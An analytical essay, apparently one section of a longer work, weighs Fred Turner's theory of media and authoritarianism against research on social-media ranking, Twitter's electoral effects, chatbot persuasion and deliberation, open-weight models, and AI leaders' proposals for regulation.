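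Two experiments during the 2024 campaign tested whether changing the order of posts in social media feeds affects hostility between the parties. After three days of observation, Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate the size of each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five gentler rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. These narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, and had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence.

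These experiments show that ranking can change political feelings, usually by a small amount. They don't measure devotion to a leader, the subject of Turner's theory. A person can intensely dislike the other party and still want courts and elections to constrain their own.

Election results give the most direct evidence against the view that Twitter helped Trump. To separate Twitter's effect from the characteristics of counties where it became popular, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, used the South by Southwest festival of March 2007, where Twitter had its breakthrough. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month still had more users years later, though they had not voted differently before Twitter existed. The researchers estimate that 10 percent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's share of the vote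 by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. They found no such effect on Republicans running for Congress.

The loss came mainly from independents and moderates. The researchers suggest that Trump's own behavior on Twitter may have put these voters off, or that tweets about him leaned toward the Democrats. If the first explanation is right, seeming unguarded wins a leader credibility with people who already share his anger but loses it with others. Turner could still be right about the bond between Trump and his base, but he would need to identify another source of votes to explain why Trump was so powerful.

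### Was it television?

Trump told CBS that he "would not be here without social media", as Bocconi University notes in its account of the Twitter study. Yet his broadest support came from older white voters without college degrees in rural areas, who are among the least likely to use social media actively. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined eight measures and found that polarization had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they acknowledge that the internet could affect people who don't use it, for instance by pushing politicians or news outlets to extremes. But they think this indirect effect would have to be very large for the internet to be the main cause of the growth in polarization.

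Television is an obvious alternative explanation. Fujiwara and colleagues note that their estimates of Twitter's effect are smaller than earlier estimates of how much Fox News helped Republicans. Munger and Phillips consider cable television, with its partisan news, the most politically important communication technology of the late twentieth century. They also place right-wing YouTube in a tradition that includes Father Coughlin's broadcasts, conservative talk radio and Fox News. If the right has flourished in one new medium after another, decentralized or not, its success on social media doesn't require an explanation that goes back to the 1960s.

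Turner argued in 2018 that decentralized media amplify one another. In "Machine Politics", he also places talk shows on radio and television in the same "ecosystem" as podcasts, blogs and social media. On this view, asking whether Twitter or television did more for Trump is a mistake, because the evening news could report a tweet to people who had never opened the app.

The Twitter study can't rule this out. It compares counties that had more users with counties that had fewer, so it misses any effect that reached all of them equally through television. Turner's reply is therefore reasonable, but it implies that decentralized media did not produce the new authoritarianism by themselves. If Trump's tweets needed broadcasters to reach most of his voters, then one-to-many media, the kind the Committee for National Morale had feared, were still responsible for much of it.

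## What the essay implies for claims that AI will democratize

The remedies at the end of *Machine Politics* are meant for social media, and Turner begins with antitrust law. He compares Facebook and Twitter to Standard Oil, and argues that companies that mine the social world should meet the standards Americans already apply to companies that mine the ground, which forbid them to pollute the land they work or injure their workers, neighbors and customers. These are two separate proposals, since antitrust law limits how far one firm can dominate a market, while rules against pollution apply to firms of any size. The rules against harm probably matter more to Turner's argument, because if Facebook were split into five companies, each would still earn its money by holding attention.

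Turner takes another proposal from Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, who argued that people and bots can silence opponents by flooding their inboxes. Turner writes that "little-used provisions of the First Amendment" could slow this down, but does not say which ones. The amendment restrains the government, but many trolls are private citizens. Part of Wu's answer, in his 2017 essay "Is the First Amendment Obsolete?", was to hold the government responsible when officials encourage private attacks on their critics. That would cover a president who sets his followers on a journalist, but not followers who act on their own.

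Turner also likes the idea of user-owned platforms. Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado, a leader of the movement for them, points out that member-owned cooperatives generate 11 percent of the electricity sold in America. But a cooperative Facebook would face disputes that an electric cooperative doesn't. Its members would have to decide whose posts to remove, and they might well vote for the feed that makes them angriest. Rural electric cooperatives also relied on legislation, growing with the help of federal loans under a 1936 law.

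Turner would probably agree, since he thinks ownership is only part of the problem. He most wants institutions that can hold competing groups to a bargain and that must "serve the public before tending to their own profits". But an authoritarian can take over institutions too. In 2019 Turner wrote that hierarchical institutions were all that stood between Americans and a cult of personality. In the 2025 interview with Sun he spoke of masked troops "disappearing American citizens on the streets", and those troops presumably answered to an institution. Premise 5 is therefore best read as a minimum. A democracy needs institutions and law, but also some way to take them back from a leader who has captured them.

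### From the users to the owners

The authoritarians in Turner's 2019 essay were mainly people who used the platforms, such as Trump and Spencer. By July 2025, when he spoke to Sun, Turner regarded the platforms' owners as authoritarians too. He said that Zuckerberg, in terms of stock structure, "runs a dictatorship, straight up", because he holds enough of a special class of Facebook's shares to decide anything he likes. Turner added that Zuckerberg doesn't have to behave like a dictator, and that the other big technology firms are also dictatorships at the top "or very close to it", even if people lower down collaborate.

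Turner also explained how founders can turn their experience of running a company into a theory of government. They make a great deal of money and take it as proof that they are doing good. Regulators then seem like obstacles, and a government that has to serve every kind of person seems wasteful compared with a smoothly running firm. Eventually the founders imagine a society run like their companies. Turner said he had met an early form of this reasoning at Google around 2006, where employees told him that providing information was good and that Google provided it. He calls the mature form "techno-fascism", and knows that many people find the word too extreme.

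Fascism is probably too strong a word for the companies themselves. A chief executive can fire people but can't jail them, and anyone can close a Facebook account. Turner told Sun that nobody has to use email either, but life without it is difficult, and that choosing a product is not the same as having "a political voice". This is a good argument that the companies have power over people, but a weaker argument that they are fascist, because fascism also involved violence and the destruction of rival parties.

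Turner developed the theme in "The Texan Ideology", which The Baffler published later in 2025. He had already discussed technology leaders' move to Texas that April, according to New Books Network's *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*. The essay opens with the car factory that Elon Musk's Tesla built outside Austin. In the passages that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Turner argues that the California of the 1990s wanted to connect everyone. Now that the network is finished, he argues, the money is in turning people's data into patterns to sell, and Texas, with its history of cattle, cotton and oil, is ideal for this kind of extraction. He adds that the state's conservative Christianity encourages people to venerate successful men as saints, which leads to "private compounds, not soup kitchens".

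*Machine Politics* already made the comparison with extraction. The new element is a group of owners with political ambitions and a religious justification for them. But a factory and a handful of rich men are weak evidence for a new ideology, and the podcast's summary leaves open whether the move to Texas will be brief. Still, the focus on owners fixes a weakness in the earlier essay. It compared platforms to communes without rules, a poor match because a platform has an owner who sets the rules. Turner no longer needs that comparison once he treats the owner as the danger.

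### What Turner says about AI

In the same interview, Sun suggested to Turner that AI might be worse than social media, because people would no longer meet other humans. He was not especially worried, and called AI "a whole lot less important than people think it is" and "an extension of search". He had lived through the fear of automation in the early 1960s and the excitement over virtual communities in the 1990s, and neither had turned out as people expected. He finds AI useful for showing him how his prose would sound to a reader of Time magazine, but would not let it interpret a historical text.

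Turner also thought the attention to AI was misplaced while the country neglected military policy, economic policy and the distribution of resources. He argued that the people pushing AI to the center of public debate are mostly those who stand to gain, and that their fears help them as much as their promises. He compared them to shoe manufacturers complaining about tariffs. He cited a 1990s article by Rob Kling and Susan Iacono on "computerization movements", which form around a new technology and insist on its importance, sometimes by criticizing it.

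Turner said he would hold his view of AI's importance "until it becomes a lot more effective than it is". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has found that this length doubles within months, and the interview was more than a year ago. The tasks are mostly software, so they are poor evidence about reading old texts as a historian would. Even so, it is hard to deny that AI has become a lot more effective since then.

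Turner's claims that AI is overrated and merely extends search assumed that AI was weak, and they now look wrong. His suspicion of AI's promoters does not need that assumption, since people can profit from a powerful technology at least as easily as from a weak one. But his suspicion was never evidence that the promoters were mistaken, and he granted that they may sincerely believe what they say.

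Turner's complaint about distraction applies less to AI if AI can do a large share of paid work, because the question of who owns it is then a question about the distribution of resources. Sun put to him the industry's argument that wild abundance would make such questions less pressing. Turner said he was all for abundance, but "when there is pie, some people try to eat more than others do", an objection that gets stronger as there is more to divide.

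### Three meanings of "democratize"

People who say that AI will democratize something may mean that more people can use it, that more people will share control over it, or that it will strengthen collective self-government. A company can give more people access without sharing control or strengthening self-government, as Facebook did.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement from July 2025, Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI that exceeds human ability and helps them create things and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". This resembles what the *Whole Earth Catalog* offered its readers. He contrasts it with the plans of unnamed others in the industry, who he says would direct superintelligence centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". But he offers users no say in how Meta trains the system. He also writes that the AI should know its users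 "deeply", through glasses that see and hear what they do, which is the arrangement Turner complained of in 2019.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in the summer of 2026 with a letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and an op-ed, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarized. He asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone. Reagan and Negroponte had relied on the same contrast. PPC Land noted that the letter omits a third possibility, in which everyone has some access and a few have far more. Meta would sell extra computing power by a "dynamic auction", which the richest bidders would usually win. PPC Land also found no mention of advertising, the business that pays for Meta, in the letter's more than 6,500 words.

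Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's warning that if other labs lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". This is almost the reverse of premise 5. Zuckerberg is surely right that it would be dangerous for a few companies or governments to have sole control of such a technology. But courts, unions and legislatures are large institutions too, and an individual can't make Meta obey a law, even with a very good AI assistant.

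The strongest example for Zuckerberg's side is a capable model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Releasing them widens access a great deal, though less than it seems, because a large model needs expensive machines that most people would have to rent.

Open release also gives more people control over a model. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards or keep using it after the company stops supporting it, and no owner can cut them off. Facebook never gave its users that much control. But the company still chose the training data and decides whether there will be another model. Meta had long championed open release, but nobody outside the company had a vote when Zuckerberg wrote in the 2025 statement that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg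 says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read that phrase as a possible retreat.

Open weights could help or harm self-government. A town could run an open model on its own computers to help residents follow the budget without sending their questions to a company, but a troll farm could use the same model to write its posts. If the town's legislature later decided that some uses were too dangerous, it could punish those uses but could not recall the copies. Open weights spread power out, which helps prevent any one party from controlling it all, but they give people no procedure for deciding what anyone may do with that power. Turner's argument bears most directly on this missing procedure, although he has not applied it to open weights himself.

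In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to do a great deal for health and against poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy and peace in the same way. The essay takes its title from a 1967 counterculture poem by Richard Brautigan about a "cybernetic meadow". Like Turner, Amodei feared that AI would improve propaganda and surveillance. They disagree about the remedy. Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead of their rivals in building the technology. Turner told Sun that makers of new devices have always attached them to stories that already move politicians, and that defending America against China is one of the oldest.

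### What chatbots do to voters

The historian Jill Lepore has called 2026 "the first AI election". According to Harvard FAS, she wrote that voters were asking chatbots how to vote and campaigns were using AI to analyze the electorate and tailor their messages. A few experiments give some idea of what conversations with chatbots can do.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The models persuaded mostly through factual claims and evidence, some of it false, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*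 (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 50% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results support Turner's general suspicion but count against his particular theory. The same technology will argue for whichever side instructs it, so whoever writes the instructions has real power. But the models worked more like a well-briefed canvasser than like Trump on Twitter, and they did not persuade people by revealing personal feelings. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade busy voters to talk to its chatbot.

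Some evidence also supports the hope that AI will democratize. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on divisive questions. A model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticized it, and the model revised it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. Mead and Bateson would have welcomed this result. Turner would point out that nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. Agreeing on a statement about taxes, for example, is much easier than paying them, and he insists that democracy needs "face-to-face negotiation" and institutions that enforce the outcome.

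Turner's history is a poor guide to chatbots in two respects. Social media let people broadcast themselves, and his theory of authoritarian charisma depends on an audience that sees its own anger in the leader's. A chatbot answers one person in private, so there is no crowd to win over. His worry about the company in the middle still applies, because the company that runs a chatbot can see everything users confide and change the answers.

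AI that can do people's jobs also raises a problem that *Machine Politics* never had to consider. Trump needed millions of people to vote for him and thousands to staff his government, and any of them could refuse. A leader who could hand much of the government's work to AI would depend less on people's consent. This is speculation, and nobody has shown that AI can replace a civil service. If it could, the danger would depend on who controls the AI and have little to do with self-expression.

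### Engineers who ask for laws

Some AI leaders now ask for political intervention, although Turner's history leads one to expect that engineers will try to avoid politics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and that he suggested letting the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on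 the same day as Anthropic.

Amodei is an engineer asking the state to take the power to stop him, which does not fit the old faith that engineering can replace politics, but the same essay retains some of that faith. He still hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company attract talent and customers until its rivals copy them, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He is also less patient with institutions than Turner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens the political system to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Turner thinks slowness is part of what makes institutions valuable. A speed limit on AI is one way to reconcile their views, since it would slow AI to a pace that a legislature might match.

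Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's plan, and the White House adviser David Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. The charge is plausible on its face, because a company near the front loses less than its rivals when everyone has to slow down, and large firms can afford auditors that small ones can't. But Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too, and a government with the power to block its next model could do it great harm. Whether the law would amount to capture depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators and which firms the rules cover.

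Turner judges an institution by whether it puts the public before its profits, and that test is more useful here than any executive's motives. It rules out letting the companies police themselves. Amodei has also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to do this, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The test also requires that people with other interests, such as workers whose jobs are at stake, help write the law. Karpf (2026) made this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks and Karpf both distrust a company that proposes its own rules, but Sacks rejects the plan for that reason, while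 Karpf wants regulation that takes power away from Amodei as well.
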